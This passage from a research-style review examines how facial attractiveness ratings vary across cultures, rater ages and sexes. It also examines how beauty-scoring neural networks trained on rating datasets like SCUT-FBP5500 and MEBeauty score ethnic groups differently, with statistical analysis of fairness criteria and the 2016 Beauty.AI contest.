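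The results for symmetry are the most surprising, because many earlier studies had found symmetrical faces more attractive. Kleisner and colleagues suspect that researchers who measure only symmetry may credit it with an effect of averageness. Making a face asymmetrical almost always makes it more distinctive, and so less average. In their photographs, asymmetry and distinctiveness had a correlation of 0.29 for women and 0.27 for men.

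### Do people everywhere rate women's faces higher?

A preference for women's faces over men's may also be universal. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Women's Faces Are Rated More Attractive than Men's Worldwide* (2026) describes the largest dataset so far, with over 1.5 million ratings from more than 28,500 people. *Both men and women rate female faces as more attractive* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Eugen Wassiliwizky and colleagues assembled it from 52 existing studies covering 76 countries and about 17,000 photographs. Raters gave women's faces higher scores on average, a difference the researchers call the Gender Attractiveness Gap. The gap was largest when women were the raters, and it disappeared when people rated themselves.

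Differences in face shape explained about a third of the gap among female raters and nearly half among male raters. The rest may come from social habits. For instance, women may learn to pay attention to other women's looks and to judge them generously.

The gap was weaker in Africa. Tarita (2025), in *Women Rate Women's Looks Higher Than Even Men*, covers an earlier version of the analysis with 28 studies, in which sub-Saharan Africa was the one region without a significant gap. In the published version, men showed no measurable gap when they rated Black faces. Women did, but it disappeared once the researchers allowed for face shape. Karel Kleisner, who worked on both this study and the ten-country one, notes that men's and women's faces differ least in shape in some African populations. He also names "lack of sensitivity to the specific aesthetics of African beauty" as a major limitation.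 (Smithsonian magazine's *People Across Cultures Find Women's Faces to Be More Attractive Than Men's* presents him as an outside commentator, but he is one of the paper's four authors.)

Japan may be another exception. Japanese raters in Sano and Kawabata's companion experiment did not score men's and women's faces significantly differently. When they added American raters, the difference between scores for men's and women's faces depended strongly on the raters' country.

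Even if people in every culture rated women as more attractive than men on average, they could still disagree about which women are attractive. For example, two panels could both score women a point higher than men on average but rank the women in opposite orders. Many models learn from the SCUT-FBP5500 ratings, which may not show this gap between women and men because the volunteers rated the two sexes in separate series.

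### Features that one culture prefers and another does not

Most of these studies took a feature from a theory and tested whether it affects the ratings. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived across cultures*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead derived the features from the ratings. Their participants were 40 White Western European and 40 Chinese men, with a median age of 23. Each man rated 1,950 computer-generated faces of 25-year-old women on a nine-point scale. Half of each group saw Western European faces and half saw East Asian ones.

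The computer varied every face at random around the average for its ethnicity, so each man's ratings could be set against the random changes. For every feature $k$ of shape or complexion, the method fits a line,

$$r_t = \beta_0 + \beta_k\,g_{kt} + e_t$$

where $r_t$ is the rating in trial $t$, $g_{kt}$ is the amount by which that face departed from the average on feature $k$, and $e_t$ is the remainder. A positive $\beta_k$ means that the man gave higher ratings as the feature increased. All the slopes together describe his taste, and averaging the slopes of 20 men gives the taste of their group. For faces of the men's own ethnicity, the preferences were:

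| Feature | Western European men | East Asian men |
|---|---|---|
| Size of face | Smaller than average | Smaller than average |
| Forehead | More prominent | More prominent |
| Eyes | Rounder, with darker lids | Rounder, with darker lids |
| Mouth | Poutier | Smaller, with redder lips |
| Nose | Smaller | Higher bridge |
| Chin | No marked preference | Pointier |
| Skin | Darker and redder | Lighter and yellower |

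The men kept many of these preferences when they judged faces of the other ethnicity. Western Europeans still preferred darker, redder skin on East Asian faces, but on those faces they also liked a pointier chin. East Asian men still preferred a high nose bridge and a pointed chin on Western faces, but cared less about light skin. Individual differences within each culture explained about as much of the variation in the men's preferences as the group averages did.

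Neither averageness nor femininity described what the men liked. The attractive features lay more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average of the faces shown. Zhan and colleagues tested femininity by comparing the direction of change that makes a face more attractive with the one that turns the average man into the average woman. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.4 in every group.

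This seems to contradict the ten-country study, in which average faces did best, but one simple rule would produce both results. Let $x$ be the list of a face's departures from the average, and let its appeal be

$$s(x) = a\cdot x - c\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The first term raises the score for departures from the average in one preferred direction, $a$, and the second lowers it for departures in any direction. Real faces depart from the average in many directions, so the first term roughly cancels out across them and more distinctive faces tend to score lower. The highest-scoring face, $x = a/(2c)$, is still some way from the average in the preferred direction, because a few kinds of departure make a face more attractive even though most make it less so. Cultures can have the same penalty for departing from the average but differ in the direction they prefer, $a$.

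All the raters in the experiment were young men, and they rated only artificial female faces. The experiment is strong evidence that these two groups of men judge beauty differently, since everyone judging one ethnicity saw faces drawn from the same range, but it can't establish how far the difference extends to women or older people.

Two other attempts to find culture-specific features are less convincing. Sano and Kawabata related Japanese and American ratings to the positions of 65 points on the face and produced pictures of what each group preferred. They conclude, for example, that Japanese raters favour raised eyebrows in men more than Americans do. But their statistical models explained between 1% and 5% of the variation in face shape. In a permutation test, which compares results with those from randomly shuffled ratings, only the models for Japanese raters judging women's faces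 were significant.

Coetzee and colleagues also struggled to explain why Scottish and South African students agreed less about African faces. Skin colour significantly predicted the South African students' ratings of African women, with a preference for lighter, yellower and redder skin, while three measures of shape predicted the Scottish students' ratings. But with only 44 women and a dozen predictors, the overall model for the South African raters was not significant, and the researchers did not directly test whether the two groups' preferences differed. The preference for lighter and yellower skin does match an earlier finding by Coetzee, Faerber and colleagues (2012) in *African Perceptions of Female Attractiveness*. They also found that African raters preferred younger and thinner African women with more even skin.

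### Five countries rating the same women

Voegeli, Schoop and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance*, avoided several of these limits. They photographed women aged 20 to 69 in Guangzhou, Lyon, New Delhi, Tokyo and Cape Town with identical equipment, and chose 36 from each city. In the same five places they recruited 120 raters each, half of them women, aged between 20 and 66. Every face got about 300 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores, combining male and female raters:

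| Raters | Chinese faces | French faces | Indian faces | Japanese faces | South African faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 43 | 46 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| French | 36 | 41 | 37 | 36 | 39 |
| Indian | 44 | 46 | 37 | 46 | 26 |
| Japanese | 36 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| South African | 37 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 38 |

Four of the five panels put the French women first, though not always by a significant margin. The South African panel put them last and the Indian women first. Raters did not simply favour their own group. Only the French raters scored their compatriots highest, and the Indian raters placed Indian women fourth out of five.

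The French and South African columns matter most for training a model. The French women would score 20 points above the South African women if the Indian panel supplied the labels, but two points below them if the South African panel did, and that two-point difference is small enough to be chance. Both panels rated the same women, so the selection of photographs cannot explain the change in ranking.

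The raters also guessed the women's ages, and every panel judged the Chinese women to be the youngest and the French women the oldest or close to it. Two ratings of the same face had a correlation of 0.63 for age but only 0.13 for attractiveness, so difficulty reading unfamiliar faces doesn't fully explain the disagreement about attractiveness. Women who looked older got lower attractiveness scores in all 25 combinations of raters and faces, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.91, which is about as close to a universal pattern as any of these studies found.

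### How panels can agree about faces but not about features

A strong shared preference can hide opposite tastes in everything else. Suppose two panels score faces by youthfulness $y$, fullness of the mouth $m$, height of the nose bridge $n$ and lightness of the skin $l$:

$$s_1 = 2y + m - l \qquad\qquad s_2 = 2y + n + l$$

Both like youth. The first also likes full mouths and darker skin, and the second likes high nose bridges and lighter skin. If the four features are unrelated to one another, the last three have a standard deviation of 1, and youthfulness has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation between the panels is

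$$r = \frac{4\sigma^2-1}{4\sigma^2+2}$$

The numerator is what the panels share, minus 1 for their opposite views on skin. The denominator is the variance of either panel's scores.

| Spread of youthfulness ($\sigma$) | Correlation between the panels |
|---|---|
| 0 (all faces equally youthful) | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 |

Two panels agree more when the faces they rate vary more in age, even though nobody's taste has changed, and the same is true of raters within a single panel. A model trained on the first panel's ratings would therefore appear to suit the second panel if the test faces covered a wide range of ages, but it would tend to rank faces of the same age in the wrong order for that panel.

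The real studies also differ in how varied their faces are. Zhan and colleagues held age and sex constant, which removes the most obvious grounds for agreement and leaves more room for cultural differences to show. The students in the St Andrews and Pretoria photographs were nearly all around 20. The faces from the Chicago Face Database looked about 27 on average and varied little in age, which may be one reason the Japanese and American panels agreed only moderately.

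The choice of raters and screens can raise or lower the measured agreement between cultures. Students in St Andrews and Pretoria are close in age and education and probably see much of the same media, so they are likely to agree more than Scots and South Africans in general. In the Japanese-American comparison, people took part on their own computers and phones. Skin looks different on different screens, which adds random variation and lowers the agreement. Voegeli and colleagues used calibrated monitors, but recruited raters in a single large city in each of five countries. They assume that Western media had influenced the raters in all five countries.

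### Societies with little outside media

People who rarely see foreign faces or media offer a better test of whether beauty standards are universal, but studies of them are few and mostly small. In 1993 Jones and Hill compared students in the United States, Brazil and Russia with indigenous adults in Paraguay and Venezuela. According to Coetzee and colleagues' summary of the study, average ratings correlated strongly among the three student groups and between the two indigenous groups, but correlations between students and indigenous raters were much lower and mostly not significant.

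The two indigenous peoples agreed with each other despite having had no contact, so neither could have learned its taste from the other. Inherited preferences could explain this agreement, but if all humans shared them, both groups should also have agreed with the students. Coetzee and colleagues suggest that the two peoples look alike because they separated fairly recently, and so grew up seeing similar faces.

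In a 2012 study by Zebrowitz and colleagues, the Tsimane, who live in relative isolation in the Bolivian rainforest, agreed moderately with American students about which faces were attractive. The correlation was 0.50 for American men's faces and 0.29 for Tsimane men's faces. But the researchers had picked the American faces, but not the Tsimane faces, from the extremes of attractiveness, and this alone could explain the difference. Rural Senegalese and British raters also agreed significantly in another 2012 study, which used only 16 American faces.

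There is some evidence from the Hadza of northern Tanzania that different cultures share a preference for average faces. Kleisner and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Apicella and colleagues in which the Hadza, like Europeans, preferred average faces, though only when judging Hadza faces and not European ones, which they seldom saw. According to Voegeli and colleagues, a comparison of Polish raters with the Yali of Papua suggests that cultures may agree more about which faces are unattractive than about which are attractive.

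### Evolution, familiarity and media

On the evolutionary account, people like certain features because ancestors who chose partners with those features had more surviving children. Average faces might indicate genetic diversity and undisturbed growth, and feminine faces might indicate fertility. If so, the same features should matter in every population, even isolated ones, and they should be associated with better health or fertility. Evidence on averageness supports the first prediction, at least for local faces. Evidence for the second is mixed. Kleisner and colleagues cite some studies that link masculine or feminine features to health and fertility, and others that found no consistent link.

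Facial symmetry made no difference to ratings in the ten-country study. Researchers have also tested a proposed link between symmetry and women's sexual behaviour. Dolan (2026) reports in *Evolutionary hypothesis linking facial symmetry to women's mating behavior fails to hold* that women with more symmetrical faces were no more sexually active than others once researchers accounted for where they lived and whether they were in a relationship.

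Evolution need not produce the same taste everywhere. Voegeli and colleagues consider it possible that people inherit preferences that adjust to local conditions, so that women might, for instance, prefer masculine men where disease is common. This idea can explain cultural differences, but researchers can test it only if they specify in advance which condition should change which preference. Zhan and colleagues interpret the Western taste for redder skin as a preference for well-oxygenated blood, and the East Asian taste for yellower skin as a preference for a diet rich in vegetable pigments. If either colour can count as a sign of health, the theory has not predicted which colour each culture would prefer.

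Familiarity is another possible explanation for the appeal of average faces. People may build up a mental prototype from the faces they see, then prefer new faces that resemble it. Two groups should then agree most about the kinds of faces both know well. That fits the higher agreement on Scottish faces, because more than half of the students at the University of Pretoria were of European descent, while only about 2% of those at St Andrews were African. It also fits the Hadza result and the weak effect of averageness on African and Indian ratings of Czech faces. Familiarity does not explain why Indian raters gave Indian women lower scores than Chinese women, or why the South African panel preferred Indian faces to South African ones.

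If people learn their standards from those around them and from the media, preferences should follow local ideas of status and change when those ideas do. Voegeli and colleagues suggest colourism, a social preference for lighter skin, as one reason the Indian raters gave South African women low scores, and connect it with caste and colonial history. They also wonder whether the prestige of French cosmetics in China and Japan raised French women's scores there. In South Africa, students preferred thinner faces, which Coetzee and colleagues say conflicts with traditional African ideals but matches those in modern African media.

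None of these studies measured what the raters had learned or from whom. The preferences that Zhan and colleagues found match popular make-up and cosmetic surgery in each culture, but surgeons and cosmetics firms may follow people's tastes as well as shape them. Raters in different countries do not seem to agree more when they spend more time on social media, although it ought to spread a common standard.

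Studies of adoptees could help separate inheritance from experience. Coetzee and colleagues mention a study of Koreans who were adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine. As adults, they recognised White faces better than Asian ones, although people usually recognise faces from their own group better. The study did not test judgements of attractiveness. If such adoptees also rated faces as their French neighbours do, and differently from people who grew up in Korea, the difference would have to come from experience.

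## Do beauty judgements change with age?

People of nearly every age give older faces lower ratings than young ones. Studies disagree about whether older raters do this as strongly as young raters, and few have checked whether the two groups rank faces of the same age in the same order. A simple equation separates these questions:

$$s_{gi} = \alpha_g - \beta_g a_i + t_{gi}$$

Here $s_{gi}$ is the average rating that age group $g$ gives face $i$, and $a_i$ is the age of the face. The group's general generosity is $\alpha_g$, the number of points a face loses per year is $\beta_g$, and $t_{gi}$ is the group's taste among faces of the same age. (Real ratings need not fall in a straight line.)

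### How far ratings fall as faces age

In *The effect of aging on facial attractiveness*, He, Workman and colleagues (2021) took photographs of 30 middle-aged people and used FaceApp, a photo-editing app, to make each person look younger than 30 and older than 60. Online, 161 adults rated every picture from 1 to 7 for beauty, elegance and gorgeousness, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The young versions scored 0.80 points higher than the middle-aged ones, which scored 0.73 points higher than the old ones. Each age group showed the same people, so the gap can't be due to better-looking people in the young group, but the app may have flattered faces while making them younger. Old faces scored higher for elegance than for beauty or gorgeousness, so the size of the drop depends partly on which quality raters judge.

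Unedited photographs give a similar picture. For *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness*, Ebner, Luedicke and colleagues had 154 German-speaking adults rate photographs of 171 people from 0 to 100. Middle-aged faces scored 10.8 points below young ones, and faces aged 69 to 80 scored 17.0 below. The averages for the youngest and oldest raters were:

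| Raters | Men's faces, young → old | Fall | Women's faces, young → old | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–31 | 30 → 19 | 11 | 45 → 18 | 27 |
| Men aged 70–81 | 51 → 42 | 9 | 56 → 40 | 16 |
| Women aged 20–31 | 40 → 25 | 15 | 52 → 31 | 21 |
| Women aged 70–81 | 44 → 25 | 19 | 48 → 28 | 20 |

Attractiveness ratings fell more for women's faces than for men's in every row, though only barely among the older women. *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance* also reports a larger fall for women's faces. In both studies, young women's faces scored higher than young men's, but old women's faces did not score higher than old men's. However, the Gender Attractiveness Gap appears "across age groups" in the 2026 worldwide dataset, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics.

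In *A greater decline in female facial attractiveness during middle age*, Maestripieri, Klimczuk and colleagues (2014) had 60 adults rate photographs of 80 people aged 35 to 65 from a university's web pages. Male raters marked down women over 50 more than men over 50. The researchers offer an evolutionary explanation, women's loss of fertility at menopause, whereas earlier researchers had mostly pointed to social standards of beauty. Both explanations predict a larger fall for women, so the ratings cannot show which is right. The sample was also small, with 12 women under 51 and 16 over. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that men rated old women's faces lower than women did, but it cites a 2011 study by Foos and Clark in which women marked down older faces more than men did.

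### Do older raters mind age less?

In the study by He and colleagues, raters over 60 made less difference between young and old faces than raters under 34 did. The same comparison is possible for the German ratings and for an Irish study by Kiiski, Cullen and colleagues (2016), *Perceptual and Social Attributes Underlining Age-Related Preferences for Faces*:

| Study and scale | Raters | Young faces | Old faces | Fall |
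|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (1–7) | 21–33 | 4.22 | 2.51 | 1.71 |
| | 60–76 | 3.83 | 2.54 | 1.29 |
| Ebner and colleagues (0–100) | 20–31 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 18.5 |
| | 70–81 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.0 |
| Kiiski and colleagues (1–7, medians) | 18–33 | 3.46 | 2.13 | 1.33 |
| | 57–87 | 4.26 | 2.88 | 1.38 |

In the first study, older and young raters gave old faces almost the same scores. The drop in scores from young to old faces was smaller among older raters because they scored young faces lower. In the German study, only the older men showed a smaller drop. Older women marked old faces down about as much as young women did, and slightly more when the faces were men's.

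The Irish raters' judgements did not differ between age groups. This may be partly because Kiiski and colleagues asked them to compare each face only with others of the same age group and sex. Older faces still received lower ratings, but the instructions could have hidden a difference in how strongly younger and older raters marked them down.

Other results are also mixed. According to He and colleagues, older raters in Foos and Clark's study gave similar scores to faces of three ages. The beauty-filter study *What is beautiful is still good* also found that the older the raters were, the less they marked faces down for looking old. *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness*, however, found that the drop in ratings for older faces did not vary significantly with the rater's age. Together, the studies suggest that older raters mark faces down for age somewhat less on average, but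 that the effect is small enough to disappear in some samples.

Older people gave higher scores overall than younger people in the German and Irish studies. In the German data, the difference again came from the men. Men over 70 gave an average score of 47 and those in the youngest group 27, while women of both ages gave about 36. However, *Attractiveness of Human Faces* (Pandeirada, Fernandes and Vasconcelos, 2020) reports almost no age difference among Portuguese adults who rated 223 young faces on a seven-point scale. Raters under 30 averaged 2.91 and those aged 50 or over averaged 2.97.

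### Do older and younger raters rank faces alike?

Two groups can penalise age equally and still disagree about which faces of similar age are more attractive. In the first of Sano and Kawabata's two experiments, 173 Japanese adults rated 400 photographs of faces that looked about 28 on average and varied little in age. The average scores from raters under 40 and over 40 did not differ significantly, but the two groups' average scores for each face had a correlation of only 0.497.

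Part of that low figure is due to chance. Each photograph had about 43 raters, so each age group's mean rested on roughly 20 people. Dividing 0.497 by the reliability of these means, if it is the same for both groups, corrects for chance. Sano and Kawabata do not report reliabilities for the two age groups, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of 20 raters for any level of agreement between individuals:

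| Correlation between two raters | Reliability of a mean of 20 | True correlation implied by 0.497 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

So the result is compatible with almost identical tastes or very different ones, depending on how well individual raters agreed. The correlation of 0.605 between the men's and women's means, also based on about 20 raters each, narrows the range. If men and women had the same taste, only chance would keep this correlation below 1. It would then equal the reliability of a mean from half the panel, and the true correlation between the age groups would be about 0.497/0.605 = 0.82. If men and women differed in taste, the reliability must be higher and the true correlation between the age groups lower. Small groups could therefore explain up to about two thirds of the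 gap between 0.497 and 1, and a real difference in taste between the age groups probably explains the rest.

Sano and Kawabata see little effect of rater age, partly because the face shapes that went with high ratings looked similar for both age groups. But face shape and ratings shared only 2% to 7% of their variation, so the groups' tastes could still differ considerably in ways that comparing these shapes would miss.

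The Irish study seems to show much closer agreement. The younger and older raters' means had a correlation of 0.82, with reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.89, so the corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.82}{\sqrt{0.92\times 0.89}} = 0.91$$

However, those faces ranged from 19 to 80 years old, and both groups gave lower scores to older ones. The correlation between ratings and the age of the face was −0.62 for the younger raters and −0.64 for the older. A partial correlation removes this shared preference for youth:

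$$\frac{0.82-(-0.62)(-0.64)}{\sqrt{(1-0.62^2)(1-0.64^2)}} = 0.70$$

Removing the effect of age also lowers the reliabilities, to about 0.87 and 0.81, and correcting for these gives a correlation of 0.83. That is close to the upper estimate from Japan, even though the raters, faces and methods differed. With a correlation of 0.83, the average ratings of two very large groups would rank two random faces of the same age in the same order about 81% of the time.

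Less is known about what the age groups disagree on. *The autumn years* (2021) reports that older adults had a weaker preference than young adults, or none, for masculinity in men's faces and femininity in women's faces, and that poor eyesight did not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people may become less inclined to judge faces as potential partners once they are less fertile. Anyone can use Pandeirada and colleagues' open data to compare how three age groups rated each face, but only about 12 people aged 50 or over rated each one, so the correction for chance would again be large.

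All these studies compare people of different ages at one time. A 70-year-old's taste may have changed since youth, or people born in the 1940s and 1950s may always have had that taste. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same people again decades later or compare people of the same age in different decades.

### Children

Children's ratings resemble adults' only loosely. Ma, Xu and Luo (2016), in *Children's Facial Trustworthiness Judgments*, had 101 Chinese children and 37 undergraduates rate 200 computer-generated faces of young men. The table gives the average agreement of one person's attractiveness ratings with the mean of a group. The figures are transformed correlations, which are nearly the same as ordinary ones when they are small. (The undergraduates' 0.60 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.54.)

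| Age | Agreement with the undergraduates' mean | Agreement with others of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Undergraduates | – | 0.60 |

Eight-year-olds agree with one another only as much as they agree with adults, so they probably don't share a standard of their own. Their ratings seem to combine a weak version of the adult standard with a great deal of personal taste or inattention. The children rated each face for attractiveness only once, so the study cannot separate taste from inattention. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements of attractiveness continue to develop until puberty, but their own sample includes no one between 12 and university age, the period over which agreement roughly doubles.

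### Young panels and older faces

Everyone who rated faces for SCUT-FBP5500 was 27 or younger, so a network trained on their ratings learns to predict young adults' opinions of older faces, even when the user is 60.

If older raters scored every face higher than young raters did by the same amount, the ranking of faces would not change, but a difference in the age penalty could change it. In He and colleagues' figures, old faces scored on average 1.29 points below young faces with older raters and 1.71 points below with young raters. Suppose older raters like one old face exactly as much as the average young face, and both groups place it equally far above the average old face. Young raters would then score it 0.42 points below the average young face. On SCUT-FBP5500's scale from 1 to 5, that would be 0.28 points, more than the best models' average error of 0.18. The real figure is probably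 smaller, since the dataset has no faces over 60 and other studies found little or no difference in the penalty.

The labels of older faces may also be less precise. In Brock University's *Race and age influence judgment of facial attractiveness* (2016), young adults and senior citizens both agreed less about older faces than about young ones. The researchers attribute this to people having a less developed mental image of a normal older face, which is a little surprising for senior citizens, who presumably see many older faces. The Irish data do not show the same pattern. The young raters' means were as reliable for old faces (0.89) as for young ones (0.88), and the reliability of the older raters' means was 0.80 for both.

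Researchers could measure how much the panel's age matters by training the same network twice, once on ratings from a young panel and once on ratings from a panel of people over 60. Both panels would rate the same photographs and have the same number of raters, so that the two sets of labels were equally precise. The researchers would then test both versions of the network against both panels' ratings of new faces. If age matters, each version should predict its own panel's ratings better than the other version does, by more than the variation between repeated training runs.

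The rating studies by Ebner, Kiiski and Pandeirada and their colleagues do not take this step. The usual way of reporting accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review of models for cosmetic surgery, observe that the benchmark datasets contain too few older faces and that evaluations focus on overall accuracy rather than results for each group.

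Much of the material for a small version of the test already exists. Ebner and colleagues published average ratings of 2,052 photographs for each age group of raters, based on about 22 ratings per group for each photograph. That is enough to fine-tune a pretrained network. The photographs show only 171 people, however, so nobody in the test set should also appear in the training set. Because both panels prefer young faces, researchers would need to compare the two versions separately on young, middle-aged and old faces.

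## Do trained models score ethnic groups differently?

Overall accuracy can hide differences between ethnic groups, so Hamel and Busch compared scores group by group. They ran their two networks, one trained on SCUT-FBP5500 and the other on MEBeauty, on each other's datasets and on FairFace. They expected the MEBeauty network to be fairer because its training faces came from six ethnic groups instead of two.

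They checked two conditions. A model meets distributional parity if its scores have the same distribution in every group, and error parity if its errors do. For any two groups $g$ and $h$ and every value $s$, this means

$$P(\hat{y}\le s \mid g) = P(\hat{y}\le s \mid h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\hat{y}-y\le s \mid g) = P(\hat{y}-y\le s \mid h)$$

A model can meet both error parity and distributional parity only if the groups have the same average label. A group's average prediction is its average label plus its average error. If a panel rated one group's photographs 0.3 points higher on average than another's, a model that made no errors would meet error parity but not distributional parity. A model that gave both groups the same average score would not meet error parity, because its average errors would differ by 0.3 points.

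### Average scores for seven groups

The two networks scored the 84,729 FairFace photographs in which the detector found a face. The table gives the averages on the common scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 corresponds to 0.4 points on SCUT-FBP5500's original scale and 0.9 points on MEBeauty's.

| Group | Network trained on SCUT-FBP5500 | Network trained on MEBeauty |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
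| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |

The first network gave Middle Eastern faces the highest average score and Southeast Asian faces the lowest. The second ranked East Asian faces first, up from fifth, and Black faces last. Black and Southeast Asian faces took the last two places in both rankings. The first network's averages for Indian, Black and Middle Eastern faces are largely extrapolations, since SCUT-FBP5500 divides its faces only into Asian and Caucasian.

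Alvero and colleagues trained networks on the same two datasets and applied them to photographs mostly from FairFace. Their SCUT-FBP5500 network scored White faces 0.23 points above Black faces on the 1-to-5 scale, while Hamel and Busch's averages imply a gap of only 0.08 points. The two teams used different networks and crops, and Alvero and colleagues also included other photograph collections, so the size of a gap depends on more than who rated the training photographs.

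Alvero and colleagues also scored faces made by 27 image generators. The SCUT-FBP5500 network ranked faces from prompts for White people first, while the MEBeauty network ranked faces from prompts for Koreans first. Both put the Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian prompts in the last three places, as did a third network trained on celebrity photographs labelled attractive or not. These results reflect both the networks' standards and the faces the generators drew for each prompt.

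Hamel and Busch found that score distributions differed among the seven FairFace groups for both of their networks (p < 0.001 in a Kruskal–Wallis test). They then compared the groups in pairs, adjusting for the number of comparisons, and counted a pair as meeting distributional parity if its difference was not significant. Only 1 of the 21 pairs met this criterion with the SCUT-FBP5500 network, and 2 of 21 with the MEBeauty network.

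### How large are the differences?

The Kruskal–Wallis test replaces the $N$ scores with ranks, from 1 for the lowest to $N$ for the highest. It then measures how far each group's average rank $\bar{R}_g$ lies from the middle rank, where $n_g$ is the number of faces in the group:

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_g n_g\left(\bar{R}_g-\frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the differences between groups stay the same, $H$ grows in proportion to $N$. A large $H$ can therefore come from large differences or just from many photographs. Dividing by $N-1$ removes the influence of sample size and gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. *Convert H statistic to Rank Epsilon / Eta Squared*, a piece of code for the statistical language R, calls this rank epsilon squared. For the SCUT-FBP5500 network, it is

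$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{H}{N-1} = \frac{1675.7}{84{,}728} = 0.020$$

Ethnic group accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. The MEBeauty network's $H$ of 1,716.8 also gives 2%. *Kruskal-Wallis Effect Size*, a manual page for the statistics tool rstatix, lists values from 0.01 to 0.06 (1% to 6%) as small for a nearly identical measure.

Such small differences are significant because the groups are so large. The group averages and the 2% together imply that the first network's scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10. The smallest gap between two groups of $n$ faces that would usually count as significant in a single comparison is then about $1.96\times 0.10\times\sqrt{2/n}$:

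| Faces in each group | Smallest significant gap | In points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 12,000 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

FairFace has about 12,000 photographs per group, so a pair of groups can fail the parity criterion because of a gap of a hundredth of a rating point. The same pair might pass with only 100 faces from each group. This criterion is a poor definition of fairness because it gets harder to meet as the sample grows. Researchers could instead decide beforehand how large a gap they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

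The SCUT-FBP5500 network's average scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring groups differ by 0.045, or 0.18 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Its typical error for a single face is about twice as large, at 0.089, so for one person this error matters more than the average difference between groups. But such errors raise some people's scores and lower others', while a group difference shifts a whole group's scores in the same direction.

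Hamel and Busch defend their strict criterion by arguing that even slight disparities can have outsized effects on marginalised groups. Whether they do depends on how people use the scores. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, a random Middle Eastern face outscores a random Southeast Asian one in about 62% of pairs. However, 2.3% of the Middle Eastern faces would score above 0.70, compared with only 0.7% of the Southeast Asian ones. A small gap in average scores can thus become a threefold difference when only the top scores count.

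### The Beauty.AI contest of 2016

An early public controversy over automated beauty scores involved this kind of selection. Youth Laboratories, a company based in Russia and Hong Kong, invited people to send selfies to Beauty.AI, a contest judged by software. According to Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016), 600,000 people entered. Of the 44 winners, 38 were white and six were Asian, and only one had visibly dark skin. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counts 36 white winners instead of 38.

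The list of winners is only weak evidence that the software treated groups differently, because most of the entrants were white. Motherboard reported that 75% were white Europeans, so a random draw would have produced 33 white winners on average, 36 or more about 19% of the time, and 38 or more about 5% of the time. Entrants from India and Africa made up about 8% of the pool, so a random draw would have produced three or four winners from those groups on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

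The developers' explanations are better evidence. Konstantin Kiselev, the company's chief technology officer, told Motherboard that its database for estimating wrinkles had many more white people than Indian people, and that this might have biased the algorithm. Alex Zhavoronkov, Beauty.AI's chief science officer, said that the software sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people when the light was too dim, so it never scored those entrants.

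Beauty.AI also differed in kind from the networks that Hamel and Busch tested. The Next Web (2016) lists five programs, which dealt with wrinkles, pimples and pigmentation, facial symmetry, the gap between real and apparent age, and similarity to models "within their racial group". Motherboard mentions only three algorithms. None of these descriptions mentions a panel's attractiveness ratings. The contest illustrates the risks of unbalanced training data and rejected photographs, but it reveals little about what networks learn from a panel's average ratings.

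### Raters, photographs or model?

A gap between two groups' average labels can come from the panel's taste or from the choice of photographs, and a model can add errors of its own. If $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the groups,

$$\Delta_{\text{scores}} = \Delta_{\text{raters}} + \Delta_{\text{photographs}} + \Delta_{\text{model}}$$

Hamel and Busch's FairFace comparison measures only the total gap in scores between ethnic groups, which can come from the raters, the photographs and the model. A gap of 0.045 could come entirely from the raters, or the raters could contribute 0.02, the photographs 0.04 and the model −0.015. To separate these contributions, researchers have to vary one source while holding the other two constant.

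*Overcome Ethnic Discrimination with Unbiased Machine Learning for Facial Data Sets* (Danner, Hadžić and colleagues) comes closest to isolating the raters' influence. It describes networks trained on ratings that Gerlach and colleagues had collected from German and Chinese students. A network trained on the German ratings scored European faces higher, and one trained on the Chinese ratings scored Asian faces higher, reproducing each panel's preference for its own group. The photographs were the same, so the reversal must come from the raters. The results appear only as bar charts, so it is hard to tell how closely the networks matched the size of each panel's preference.

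Human raters can also give Black faces a low average score, as they did for the South African women in the five-country study by Voegeli and colleagues.

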